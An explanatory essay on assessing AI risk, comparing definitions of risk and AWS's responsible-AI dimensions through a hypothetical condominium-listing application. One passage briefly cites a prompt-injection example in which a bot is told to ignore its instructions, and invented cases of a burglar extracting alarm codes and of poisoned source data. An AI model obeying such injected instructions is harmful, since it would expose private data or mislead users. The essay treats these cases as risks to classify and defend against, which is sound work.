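# AI risk as possible adverse events across the dimensions of responsible AI

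## Responsible-AI dimensions and the assessment of an AI system

An AI system assessment is a structured review in which an organisation works out what harm an AI system could do and whether it can accept that risk, usually before putting the system into use. The system includes one or more machine-learning models and the data, software and safeguards around them. Many organisations start from a list of qualities a good system should have, such as fairness, privacy, safety and robustness. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls each quality on its list a dimension of responsible AI. It defines responsible AI as designing, developing and using AI so as to maximise benefits and minimise risks. The organisation lists the dimensions, asks what could go wrong under each, and rates the answers.

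AWS's *Learn how to assess the risk of AI systems*, a guide for companies that build AI products, gives a plain account of the method. A team first describes what the system is for and whom it affects. The team then identifies harmful events that could result, using the dimensions of responsible AI as prompts, and rates each event by how likely it is and how severe it would be. Microsoft's impact assessment guide takes a similar approach, covering intended uses, stakeholders, and potential benefits and harms.

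### Who carries out the assessment, and what it decides

The organisation that builds or deploys an AI system normally carries out the assessment. AWS wants product, engineering, science, sales and security staff to take part, and to consider how social norms affect their judgement of what is likely or serious. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is meant for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It gives guidance on when to assess, who is responsible and who approves the result. AWS requires anyone who uses its AI services for consequential decisions, such as those on hiring, lending and access to housing, to evaluate the risks of their use and to add human oversight and testing.

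A weakness of self-assessment is that the people rating the risks may also be the people who want to ship the product. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, includes "effective challenge" in sound practice, meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The guidance is not binding, but it sets a stricter ideal than AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a longer manual in which builders decide for themselves which questions apply.

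AWS divides the work of the Lens into eight areas. Early on, the team checks that the problem needs AI, assesses benefits and risks, and sets release criteria, which are measurable thresholds the system must meet before anyone uses it. After designing the datasets and the system, the team makes the main decision, whether to release the system, by weighing the benefits it has found against the remaining risks. The team continues to monitor the system after release and can still withdraw it.

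Each organisation decides how much risk to accept, within the law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not set a general level in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is now revising. But it says development and deployment should stop where severe harms are already occurring, significant ones are imminent, or catastrophic risks are present, until someone can manage the risk. A good assessment result does not establish legal compliance, and AWS tells readers not to use the Lens as a compliance checklist.

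### How principles became lists

The lists of responsible-AI dimensions grew out of AI ethics statements that companies and international bodies issued in the late 2010s. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) mention Google's and Microsoft's 2018 principles and those adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Such principles set out what AI in general ought to respect, so an engineer cannot directly test a particular product against them.

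*Responsible AI in Practice* (Sephus, 2022), a set of AWS slides, quotes the OECD's call for AI that is "innovative, trustworthy and that respects human rights and democratic values" and links it by an arrow to "dimensions of responsible AI". It then presents six dimensions, each as a question. The fairness question is whether the system performs worse for some subpopulations in a harmful way, and the robustness question is how hard the system is to confuse or fool. Questions like these are useful in practice because a team can find out the answers.

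The six questions no longer cover democratic values, and they cover human rights only in part, as privacy or as fairness between groups. The remaining topics are roughly those a product team could examine in its own product. Allison-Hope and colleagues, most of them Google staff, would rather start from international human rights law. They argue that courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting it and that it gives a more complete list of what can go wrong.

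By November 2025 the AWS list had ten dimensions, after AWS separated privacy from security and added safety, controllability (the means to monitor and steer a system) and veracity (factual correctness). In *Responsible AI*, an overview for customers, AWS groups the same ten under eight headings and describes them as technical properties inherent in every AI system. That seems too strong, because governance, for one, concerns how the companies in the supply chain conduct themselves, which inspecting the software would not reveal. According to *Foundations of Responsible AI*, a course text that follows the AWS scheme, the dimensions depend on the organisation and on how mature its practice is, which is a looser and probably more accurate description.

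One reason to keep the dimensions on any list separate, instead of merging them into one score, is that strength in one does not make up for failure in another. For example, NIST considers a system undesirable if it is highly secure but unfair, or accurate but impossible to interpret.

### A system that describes condominiums

AWS opens the Lens with the example of a generative AI application, one that produces new text or images. The application writes sales descriptions of condominiums (individually owned flats in a shared building), using facts it retrieves about each property from private and public data sources. It also handles pictures that people upload and pictures that it generates.

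AWS asks five questions about this application. It does not say which dimension each belongs to, but its definitions make this fairly clear. Fairness, which AWS defines as considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders, covers whether the text is equally welcoming to every demographic group of buyers. Veracity covers whether the features of the flat are accurate, with nothing "hallucinated" (invented by the model). Privacy covers whether private details about owners or past occupants leak into the text.

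The two questions about images are harder to assign to a dimension. AWS asks whether uploaded images are free of unsafe content. AWS defines safety as blocking harmful output and misuse, so this question about an input fits under safety only if the upload counts as misuse or the image might reappear in the listing. AWS also asks whether generated images are both accurate and protected by watermarking. Accuracy again falls under veracity. Watermarking fits transparency best, since it can help a buyer learn that the image was generated.

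These questions leave out five of the ten dimensions. An assessor who worked through the full list would also ask what the application writes when half the property record is blank (robustness), or whether an estate agent could trace a claimed sea view to its source record (explainability). The list is mainly useful for raising problems that are easier to forget, such as incomplete records. Most teams would now think of fairness and invented facts without it.

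### The working vocabulary

One hypothetical failure in the condominium system is enough to introduce the terms an assessor needs. Suppose the private records contain a note that the last occupant moved out after a stroke, and the application includes this detail in a published description.

| Term | Meaning | In the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension | One quality on a list for judging an AI system | Privacy |
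| Stakeholder | Anyone who builds or uses an AI system, or whom it affects | The past occupant, who has never touched the application |
| Hazard | A source or condition from which an adverse event could arise | Records that mix medical notes with room sizes and reach the model unfiltered |
| Adverse event | Something that could happen because of an AI system and would leave a person, group, organisation or environment worse off | The application publishes the fact of the stroke |
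| Harm | The damage an adverse event does to someone or something | The occupant's loss of privacy, and the distress that follows |
| Likelihood | How probable or how frequent an event is, as a number or a category | One description in 2,000, say |
| Severity | How bad the consequences would be for a given stakeholder | Serious for the occupant, trivial for a buyer |
| Inherent risk | The risk before anyone applies safeguards | The rating when raw records go straight to the model |
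| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards | The rating once a filter removes personal details, allowing for those it misses |

The stakeholder row deserves more care than it usually gets. AWS notes that some stakeholders are easy to overlook, and NIST adds that the communities a system may harm are not always its direct users. The occupant is both easy to overlook and not a direct user. A team that interviewed only agents, sellers and buyers would miss the person with the most to lose, and would probably rate the event as minor. Severity therefore depends on who is affected, and AWS has the team rate the risk separately for each stakeholder along each relevant dimension.

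Two of the terms, "AI hazard" and "inherent risk", have other meanings elsewhere. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) applies "AI hazard" more broadly, to any event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. If an agent spotted the sentence about the stroke just before publication, that would be a hazard in the OECD's sense. It would be an "AI incident", the OECD's term for cases of actual harm, if the sentence were published and breached the occupant's rights. Bank regulators use "inherent risk" for the risk that comes from how a model is built, such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its inputs. In the table, as in AWS's usage, the term means risk without safeguards.

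### Model, system and enterprise

AWS distinguishes three levels at which an organisation can look for risk. Model risk concerns the vulnerabilities and uncertainties of a machine-learning model on its own, such as a language model's tendency to generate false but plausible details. AI system risk concerns the impact of the complete system in operation. Enterprise risk covers any threat to the organisation, whether financial, operational or strategic, and most of it may be unrelated to AI.

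The method of dimensions works at the middle level, and the stroke example shows why. No flaw in the language model is needed for that event. The model may have summarised its input perfectly. The trouble came from a decision to connect it to private records, and from the lack of a filter or a human reader between the model and the public. Someone who tested the model alone would have found nothing wrong. The bank regulators make the same observation about their own field: a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it. Their definition of model risk takes in the decisions that people make on the strength of a model's output, so the border between model and system is less tidy than the three levels suggest. (Their guidance would not reach the condominium application in any case. It deals with financial consequences and leaves generative AI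 out of scope.)

Harm also depends on what people use the system for, so the assessment starts from a use case, which is a specific situation in which specific people use an AI system for a specific goal. AWS suggests writing down the business problem, the stakeholders, the workflow, and the key inputs and outputs. The same language model could describe flats for sale or rank mortgage applicants. An invented detail might waste a buyer's afternoon in the first use and keep someone from getting a home in the second. AWS advises teams to define the use case narrowly, which makes risks easier to identify, reduce and test for. AWS does not offer the Lens for designing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt to many tasks.

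This focus on a single use can make assessment difficult, because the knowledge an assessor needs is often split between the company that developed the system and the one that deploys it. According to NIST, developers of an AI system often do not know how others will use it, and the organisations that deploy it may not recognise that their particular use brings risks the developer never considered. An estate agency that rents a language model, for example, knows its own listings well but knows very little about the model's training data. The use can also change after the assessment. AWS's *Architecting for AI excellence* (2025) warns that people often use applications in ways the developers did not anticipate. If agents began asking the condominium application which neighbourhoods would suit a particular family, fairness would become a much more serious concern, and the original assessment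 would no longer cover how the system was being used.

Organisations should also pass system-level results upwards. NIST wants them to manage AI risks together with their other risks, such as cybersecurity, and AWS asks them to align the three levels. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a way to do this for information technology in general. Teams keep running records of the risks they have identified, called risk registers, which feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. The interests at stake can change as results move up. To the occupant, the published note is a loss of privacy. To the estate agency's board, it is a possible lawsuit or some bad publicity, and it may not harm the company at all if the occupant never finds out or never complains. A board that looked only at enterprise risk could reasonably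 ignore the note, but the people assessing the system cannot, as long as the occupant is on their list of stakeholders.

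## What it means to define risk by possible adverse events

An assessor who writes "the application publishes a past occupant's stroke" has described an adverse event. On AWS's reading, this becomes a risk only when the assessor adds a likelihood and a severity. Standards bodies, EU lawmakers and risk analysts word their definitions of risk differently, and some of the differences would change what the assessor writes down.

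### The definitions in use

ISO (2018) gives the broadest definition in its general risk-management guidelines, ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. Events appear only in a note, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk*. According to the note, people usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. A third edition of the guidelines, ISO's *Risk management*, is at the committee-draft stage.

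Safety engineers use a narrower definition of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for writers of safety standards better known as Guide 51, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The EU AI Act's *Article 3* uses almost the same words.

ISO and IEC define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so a leaked medical note would count only if it led to one of these. The AI Act doesn't define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which suggests that lawmakers had a broader notion in mind.

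NIST defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be positive or negative. For negative impacts, it calls risk a function of how much harm the event would do and how likely the event is.

The most detailed account is much older and comes from engineering, with nuclear power as its main example. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the full set of these triplets.

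| Definition | What is uncertain | What goes with it | Can the outcome be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Anything that bears on objectives | The deviation from the expected | Yes |
| Guide 51 | Whether harm occurs | Severity of the harm | No |
| EU AI Act | Whether harm occurs | Severity of the harm | No |
| NIST | Whether an event occurs | Magnitude of its consequences | Yes |
| Kaplan and Garrick | Which scenario occurs | Damage in that scenario | No |

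### Why Kaplan and Garrick kept the whole set

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)} for i = 1, 2, …, N, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The scenarios must not overlap. If the analyst sorts them by damage and adds up their probabilities starting from the most damaging, each running total is the chance of suffering at least that scenario's damage. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of these totals against damage a risk curve.

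Here is a made-up case for the condominium application, counting only money that a buyer loses through a false description.

| Scenario | Probability per description | Loss | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong room size, wasted trip | 1 in 100 | $20 | 1.101% |
| Wrong building age, needless survey | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | 0.101% |
| Invented parking space, buyer overpays | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | 0.001% |

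Reducing this table to one number, as many people would, hides how large a single loss could be. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula for a single scenario as E(dᵢ) = pᵢ · dᵢ, probability times damage. Summing over the three rows gives an expected loss of $0.20 + $0.50 + $0.20 = $0.90 per description. An application whose only fault cost somebody $90 once in every 100 descriptions would have the same expected loss, but nobody could lose $20,000 through it. Kaplan and Garrick called "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They thought a single number was "not a big enough concept" and wanted the whole curve.

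When two risk curves cross, neither system is plainly riskier than the other. Analysts can force a ranking by weighting each amount of damage and taking an average, but this loses a great deal of information. The average is most of what a company needs to know if it issues millions of descriptions and compensates every buyer, but it is almost useless to a buyer who overpaid.

### One record for the condominium system

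Kaplan and Garrick allowed damage to have several components, such as deaths and lost property, which the analyst records separately. AWS divides risk further by having teams rate it by stakeholder and dimension, so a record needs two more entries than Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. AWS gives no formula, but we can write a record as r = (e, d, k, ℓ, v), where the entries are event, dimension, stakeholder, likelihood and severity. The risk of the system in a given use is then the set of all its records. One record might look like this, again with invented numbers.

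| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event (e) | A published description mentions a lift in a building that has none |
| Dimension (d) | Veracity |
| Stakeholder (k) | A buyer who uses a wheelchair |
| Likelihood (ℓ) | 1 in 20,000 descriptions: 1 in 1,000 invents a lift, and 1 in 20 of those costs such a buyer a journey |
| Severity (v) | Moderate: a wasted trip to a flat the buyer cannot enter |

The assessor would write separate records for the estate agency and for a buyer who climbs stairs easily, each with its own likelihood and severity. The same event can also appear under a second dimension. If invented lifts appeared mainly in descriptions of cheaper buildings, the assessor would add a record under fairness.

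### Where the texts diverge

Kaplan later kept two mock theorems on his office wall for arguments about terms. According to one, half the trouble comes from people using different words with the same meaning. That explains some of the differences between these definitions, but not all.

The likelihood entry above is the probability of harm, as in the AI Act. An assessor who followed NIST's wording exactly would enter the probability of the event, 1 in 1,000. This is also legitimate if the severity entry accounts for the 19 in 20 false descriptions that don't cause a wheelchair user a wasted trip. Pairing the event's probability with the harm's severity is a mistake, because it makes the wasted trip look twenty times more likely than it is. This mistake is easy to make when different people fill in the two columns.

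Some guides also turn NIST's "composite" measure of risk into a product. AWS attributes to NIST the view that one can estimate risk as a "multiplicative measure", probability times magnitude, and the course text *Foundations of Responsible AI* repeats this as likelihood times severity "per the NIST framework". Multiplication is one way to combine the two quantities, so AWS does not contradict NIST, but NIST did not specify it. Aven (2010), which collects definitions of risk from the literature, lists expected loss separately from a plain combination of probability and consequences. Multiplication also requires numerical severities whose ratios are meaningful. "Moderate" times 1 in 20,000 has no value, and on a scale from 1 to 5, a harm that scores 4 need not be twice as bad as one that scores 2. AWS itself then suggests a risk matrix, a lookup table that need not involve multiplication.

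AWS also writes that risk is "not a potential harm but the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and then has assessors identify potentially harmful events. These are consistent if the events are only inputs to the team's estimate of risk, which is roughly what ISO's note describes. But the consultancy Risk Doctor (2020) objects to ISO's short definition, which AWS borrowed, because if risk literally "is" an effect, then delays, accidents and damaged reputations are themselves risks. The definition is therefore weak support for AWS's distinction between risk and harm, since a literal reading comes close to erasing it. The AWS Lens uses "risk" in another sense, to label how much a reader's project could suffer if the team skipped a recommended practice.

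The word "objectives" makes a bigger difference. ISO wrote its guidelines for risks that organisations face, so the past occupant's privacy counts only if the estate agency has made it an objective or expects to be sued. An assessment that starts from adverse events and stakeholders doesn't require either condition, which is probably the best reason to prefer it for AI systems.

Defining risk by adverse events also excludes the good outcomes that ISO and NIST include. Ordinary usage supports this. According to a note to another ISO definition in the glossary of the European Union Agency for Railways, people sometimes use "risk" for negative consequences only. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an heir who does not yet know whether the estate is worth $1 million or $2 million faces uncertainty, but hardly risk.

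A team that recorded only possible adverse events would have no reason to release anything, so it also has to record the benefits. Kaplan and Garrick held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes one on only for the benefits that come with it, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available with less risk. AWS has teams list benefits separately from adverse events. Under *Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, a page of AWS's Lens, the team adjusts any thresholds on harm that would make the benefits harder to achieve.

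### A bias that is always present

Suppose the condominium application always describes flats in one part of a city slightly less warmly than similar flats elsewhere. "Event" seems the wrong word for this bias, because it is a standing condition rather than something that happens on a particular day.

Workplace safety has had the same difficulty, since steady noise can deafen a worker without any accident. The definition in ISO 45001, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Occupational health and safety risk* entry reproduces, therefore includes "hazardous event(s) or exposure(s)". An assessor of AI risk can borrow this wording, or can treat the bias as the hazard and record its result as the event. In this case, the event is that a seller gets fewer enquiries, or a lower price, than a neutral description would have brought. The second option keeps the record in its usual form and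 requires the assessor to state who loses what.

It also separates probability from frequency, which a single likelihood figure would mix up. Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" for a state of knowledge and "frequency" for how often something happens in repeated trials. Before any testing, a team might give a 30% probability that the bias exists and think that, if it does, it makes 1 seller in 50 lose a sale. Multiplying gives 0.6%, but the true frequency is either zero or 2%, and a test could show which. In their fuller definition, Kaplan and Garrick keep this kind of doubt visible by replacing the single likelihood in each triplet with a probability distribution over frequencies.

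### A harm that is certain

Some harms are certain to occur. Running the application uses electricity, and generating some of that electricity emits greenhouse gases. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) count emissions from AI systems among the risks of AI. On a strict reading of ISO's definition, these emissions are not a risk because there is no uncertainty about whether they will occur. Kaplan and Garrick likewise required both uncertainty and damage. Under Guide 51 and the AI Act, an assessor can treat the emissions as a risk with a probability of one. NIST also takes the inclusive view, listing severe harms that are already occurring among its examples of unacceptable risk.

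It seems right to keep harms that are certain to happen in the record, if only because leaving them out would reward a company for being sure that its harms will occur. But more estimation will not help with a harm that everyone expects, so the team has to prevent it, compensate for it or justify accepting it.

Many harms that are uncertain for any one person are practically certain to happen to someone. If each description has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a wasted journey by a wheelchair user, and the estate agency produces 100,000 descriptions a year, it should expect about five such journeys in that time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99%. "Very unlikely" is therefore accurate only for a single description. A likelihood entry without a unit, such as per description or per year, can mislead by several orders of magnitude.

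### An event whose probability nobody can estimate

A fraudster could use the application to write convincing advertisements for flats that do not exist, and collect deposits on them. An assessor can describe this outcome but has no meaningful probability to attach to it. In their chapter of Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality* (2025), the Milan philosophers call this situation severe uncertainty, and they think it is common with general-purpose models. They argue that before large-scale use, one can foresee that somebody will get such a model to write malicious software, but it is unclear how anyone could estimate the probability. They want assessments to allow for uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

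Kaplan and Garrick would have denied that such a case exists. For them, a probability expresses a degree of confidence, which anyone can calibrate. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence you would have in drawing number 632 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. You can compare that with your confidence in any other event, including one that can happen only once. In their view, people need probability precisely when data are scarce. They added a category for scenarios that nobody has thought of. The fact that no such scenario has occurred is evidence, and one can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new information, to take it into account.

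If a team initially considers every frequency of fraud equally plausible and then sees 10,000 descriptions without a fraud, by Bayes' theorem it should be 95% confident that the true frequency is below about 3 in 10,000. But the calculation assumes that future users will resemble past ones. Fraudsters tend to arrive once a tool is popular, so this assumption is weakest for the event the team is trying to estimate. A team with different initial beliefs about how common fraud is could also get a very different answer from the same data.

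A number that depends so heavily on its starting point should not go in the same column as a measured error rate, though Kaplan and Garrick are right that a number is always available. The assessor can instead enter a wide range, or leave the likelihood blank and still fill in the severity. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low, so a blank entry should not be treated as low because nobody has seen the event yet.

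### A harm visible only across thousands of outputs

AWS asks whether the descriptions are equally welcoming to every group of buyers, which can't be judged from a single description. Suppose the phrase "sought-after" appears in 50% of descriptions in one district and 52% of those for comparable flats in another. A reader who checked the descriptions one at a time would find nothing to object to. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test, a team would need nearly 10,000 descriptions from each district.

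The definition can handle this case if the assessor treats many outputs together as one event, such as "over a year, sellers in the first district receive fewer enquiries than comparable sellers in the second", and treats the stakeholder as a group. NIST lists groups, communities and society among those who can suffer harm. AWS's example of a low fairness risk is a system whose outputs differ negligibly between demographic groups, which is a comparison of groups and not of individual outputs. The Royal Society's 1983 definition, which the Milan philosophers quote as the classic one, also helps because it attaches the probability of an adverse event to "a stated period of time".

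Severity is harder to settle. If 5,000 sellers each lose a little, the harm is minor for each of them and perhaps serious in total, and the definition does not specify which the assessor should enter. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, came closer to dealing with this through a separate definition of "significant risk". That definition covered the intensity and duration of the effects and whether they reached one person, many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 has no such definition.

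### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Zanotti and colleagues think that probability and severity are not enough to assess or reduce AI risks. They borrow a scheme from the study of natural disasters, which divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. If any of the three is missing, there is no risk. With a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, including how often it happens and how violent it is. (Guide 51 uses "hazard" more narrowly, to mean only a potential source of harm.) Exposure is the people and buildings within reach. Vulnerability is how badly the eruption would affect them, given their shelters, supplies and evacuation plans.

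The argument for the scheme is that AI systems can be risky for different reasons. A program that detects skin cancer may be more accurate than a doctor, but a missed tumour can kill, so the main concern is the hazard. A recommender system, which chooses the videos or products that a website shows, may have little effect on any one person, but it reaches almost everyone who uses the platform, so the main concern is exposure. Social robots for older people or for children with autism work in small, supervised settings and mostly make social blunders, so the main concern is the vulnerability of the users.

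Each part also has its own remedies. Governments reduced a hazard when they banned asbestos, engineers reduce exposure when they close a cracked bridge, and a spam filter makes its user less vulnerable. For a general-purpose model whose hazards nobody can list in advance, Zanotti and colleagues suggest limiting the number of users at first and watching what happens. But they admit that some harms may appear only at full scale.

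The best reply is that the usual definition already contains most of this. According to a note in ISO/IEC's Guide 51, the probability of harm includes exposure to the hazardous situation, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The lift record shows how. Suppose that 1 description in 1,000 invents a lift, that 1 in 4 of those reaches an interested wheelchair user, and that 1 in 5 such users travels without checking. Then:

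P(harm) = 1/1,000 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20,000.

Zanotti and colleagues largely grant the point. They explain in a footnote that their scheme is a further analysis of risk that helps people find ways to reduce it, not a rival definition. The scheme is good advice on record-keeping. A team can't tell what to fix from the figure 1 in 20,000 alone, but the three factors suggest checking lifts against building records, releasing the application in one district first, or telling readers to confirm access before they travel.

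Part of their argument still holds despite the reply. Exposure in Guide 51 concerns whether a person meets the hazard, but their definition also covers how many people do. If a recommender system grew from a thousand users to a billion while the probability and severity of harm for each user stayed the same, a rating based on those two numbers would not change. The assessor therefore has to record the number of people exposed, and the stakeholder entry is a natural place for it. For example, the entry could read "wheelchair users looking for a flat in this city, about 400 a year" instead of "a buyer who uses a wheelchair".

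## The adverse events that belong to each dimension

The course text *Dimensions of Responsible AI*, a companion to *Foundations of Responsible AI*, defines risk in a way that allows one adverse event to fall under several dimensions. An assessor needs the definitions of the dimensions to decide where an event belongs. The table gives the AWS Lens definitions, lightly shortened, each with an invented event from the condominium application.

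| Dimension | Definition | Adverse event | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Having mechanisms to monitor and steer the system's behaviour | The application keeps naming the wrong school district. The team can stop it only by shutting everything down, so the error stays up for three weeks | Parents who view or buy the wrong flats |
| Privacy | Appropriately obtaining, using and managing data | A description mentions that the owner is getting divorced, and buyers bid lower | The seller |
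| Security | Protecting data and models from theft and adversarial inputs | A burglar types a request that makes the application print alarm codes from its private records | The residents |
| Safety | Blocking harmful output and misuse | A description invites visitors to relight an old gas boiler to see that it works | A visitor who suffers burns |
| Veracity | Achieving factually correct outputs | The text gives the yearly service charge as $1,200, but the record has $4,200 | The buyer |
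| Robustness | Achieving correct outputs for both expected and unexpected inputs | A form scanned upside down produces an empty description, and nobody sees the flat for a week | The seller |
| Fairness | Considering impacts on different groups of stakeholders | Owners who fill in the form in Spanish get duller descriptions and fewer enquiries | Spanish-speaking sellers |
| Explainability | Having mechanisms to understand the system's behaviour | A buyer asks whether the building really allows dogs. Nobody can find the source of the claim, and the sale falls through | The buyer and the seller |
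| Transparency | Enabling stakeholders to make informed choices about engaging with the system | A buyer mistakes the text for an agent's own inspection, skips the survey and later finds damp | The buyer |
| Governance | Incorporating best practices into the AI supply chain, including providers and deployers | The supplier swaps the model without notice, nobody at the agency has the job of retesting, and a month of descriptions omits known defects | Buyers |

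### Privacy, security and safety

AWS's definition of privacy covers how data is used as well as whether it is kept secret. In the divorce example, the agency held the record legitimately but used it in a way the owner would not have agreed to. A privacy event can also occur without a record. NIST (2023) warns that AI systems can infer private facts about people, as the application would if it detected grab rails in a photograph of the bathroom and wrote "adapted for a disabled owner".

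A security event typically involves an adversary, and it may involve no personal data at all. A rival agency could plant false reports of damp in a public source that the application reads. This would be data poisoning, which NIST lists among the common security concerns. The theft of the alarm codes is both a security event and a privacy event. AWS's *Responsible use*, guidance for customers of its Nova models, puts security and privacy under a single heading, perhaps because such cases are common. They are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Tighter access controls might have stopped the burglar, but they would not have prevented the privacy event involving the divorce.

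A common rule of thumb for the other boundary is that safety concerns harm the system does to people, while security concerns attacks on the system. The definitions NIST uses roughly fit this. A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access. The sentence about the boiler is a safety event because it could injure someone without any attack, and it would still be one if the instructions were accurate.

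The rule works less well for misuse, which AWS places under safety even though a person misusing a system is also an adversary. The course text's example of a security incident is a prompt telling a journalism bot to ignore its other instructions and produce insults, yet it lists prompt injection, the usual name for this kind of attack, under safety. An assessor can avoid the conflict by treating the malicious prompt as a hazard and classifying the event that results. The event belongs under safety if readers see the insults, or under security if the prompt extracts alarm codes.

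### Veracity and robustness

AWS's definition of robustness includes correct outputs for expected inputs, so the wrong service charge would be a failure in both dimensions. NIST separates them better by defining accuracy as closeness to the true value and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. An application that understated every service charge by the same amount, however messy the form, would be robust but untruthful. The upside-down form caused a failure of robustness but not of truthfulness, because an empty description contains nothing false. When the cause of an error is unclear, a team can rerun the system on a clean copy of the input. If the error disappears, it was more likely a robustness failure.

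*Dimensions of Responsible AI* divides both dimensions further. It lists four kinds of robustness: to noise, such as misspelt words; to topics scarce in the training data, such as a flat in a converted water tower; to inputs crafted to mislead the model; and across different tasks. Robustness to crafted inputs overlaps with security.

Veracity has five parts in the same text: source credibility, factuality, coherence, completeness and correct timing. Completeness makes the most difference to an assessment. A description could be true in every sentence yet leave out a $30,000 roof repair that every owner will soon have to help pay for. This omission might pass under AWS's definition, which mentions only factual correctness. The broader reading seems better, because the buyer loses the same money whether the description is false or incomplete.

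AWS applies its own headings loosely in *Incorporating responsible AI into generative AI project prioritization*, which compares two hypothetical marketing projects, one that writes product descriptions and one that generates advertising images. Under "veracity and robustness", the entry for the images is about whether they are realistic enough to avoid the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost but not quite lifelike. An unsettling image may be bad advertising, but it isn't necessarily false or the product of a fragile system.

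### Fairness and controllability

A fairness event involves at least two groups, because the harm is that one group fares worse than another. If the application handles other languages badly, the Spanish-speaking owners' problem is also a robustness failure. It is a fairness event because most of the people who submit forms in Spanish belong to one group.

An assessor can check whether a problem is only one of fairness by asking whether it would go away if everyone fared equally badly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision making Charts* (2025) includes, among harms to physical safety, software that fails to detect pedestrians because of their skin colour. If the software missed everyone as often as it misses people with darker skin, the unfairness would end but more people would be injured. The assessor therefore records both that a car may hit a pedestrian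 and that pedestrians with darker skin are more likely to be hit.

Controllability and governance both concern keeping a system in check, but controllability is about whether the means exist, and governance is about whether somebody has the duty to use them. According to the course text, a system can be steered with better prompts, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the model), and added components, such as tools that retrieve documents. The text also calls for regular monitoring, because performance declines as data and policies change. In the school-district example, the team knew about the error but had no way to suppress that one claim, which was a failure of controllability. If the team had had a switch but left it unused for three weeks, the same parents would have been harmed by a failure of governance.

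### Explainability, transparency and governance

For NIST, transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" it made a decision, and interpretability covers "why" and what the result means to the user. For AWS, transparency concerns people's choices about dealing with the system, so it matters most before they rely on an output, while explainability matters once there is an output to question. An agency could label every description as machine-written and still be unable to trace the claim about dogs, or it could trace every claim without telling buyers anything.

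AWS defines explainability in two ways. The Lens refers to understanding the system's behaviour, while AWS's overview for customers refers to "understanding and evaluating system outputs". The course text's example is a system that cites the passages it used to compose an answer. Such citations would largely meet the second definition, but would be much less useful to an engineer trying to work out why the application describes some neighbourhoods more warmly than others.

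Governance is mostly about the other nine dimensions. Sephus asks how an organisation makes sure that all stakeholders carry out responsible AI practices. The governance entries in AWS's comparison of the marketing projects are about copyright. In them, AWS favours suppliers that offer indemnification, a promise to cover the customer's losses if somebody sues over the model's output. This moves the cost from the marketing company to its supplier, but it wouldn't help a photographer whose work a generated image had copied. Indemnification therefore shouldn't change the severity in a record with the photographer as stakeholder.

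### An objection: opacity alone harms nobody

One can argue that these last three dimensions have no adverse events of their own. A risk requires an event that affects someone. Opacity by itself makes nobody worse off, since a buyer who receives an accurate, fair and harmless description loses nothing by not knowing how the software produced it. Nor does a missing policy or an unlabelled text harm anyone by itself. On this view, an assessor who looks for events under these headings would either find none or rename events that belong to other dimensions.

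AWS's table for the marketing projects gives the objection some support. The explainability entry is "No risks identified" for both projects. The transparency entry is an instruction to disclose that the descriptions are AI-generated, with a severity of "S" for small. A disclosure is a safeguard and has no severity, so the rating presumably refers to what would happen without it, which the table doesn't describe. Other rows also contain requirements, but the adverse events they are meant to prevent are obvious. "Language must be age-appropriate", for example, implies that a child might read something unsuitable.

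Academic work can give just as little detail about these adverse events. In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) pair each principle in Australia's AI ethics framework with the risks it is meant to reduce. The risks are unfair treatment for fairness, and data breaches and misuse for privacy and security. For accountability, the risk is "lack of accountability for negative impacts", which only restates the principle in the negative.

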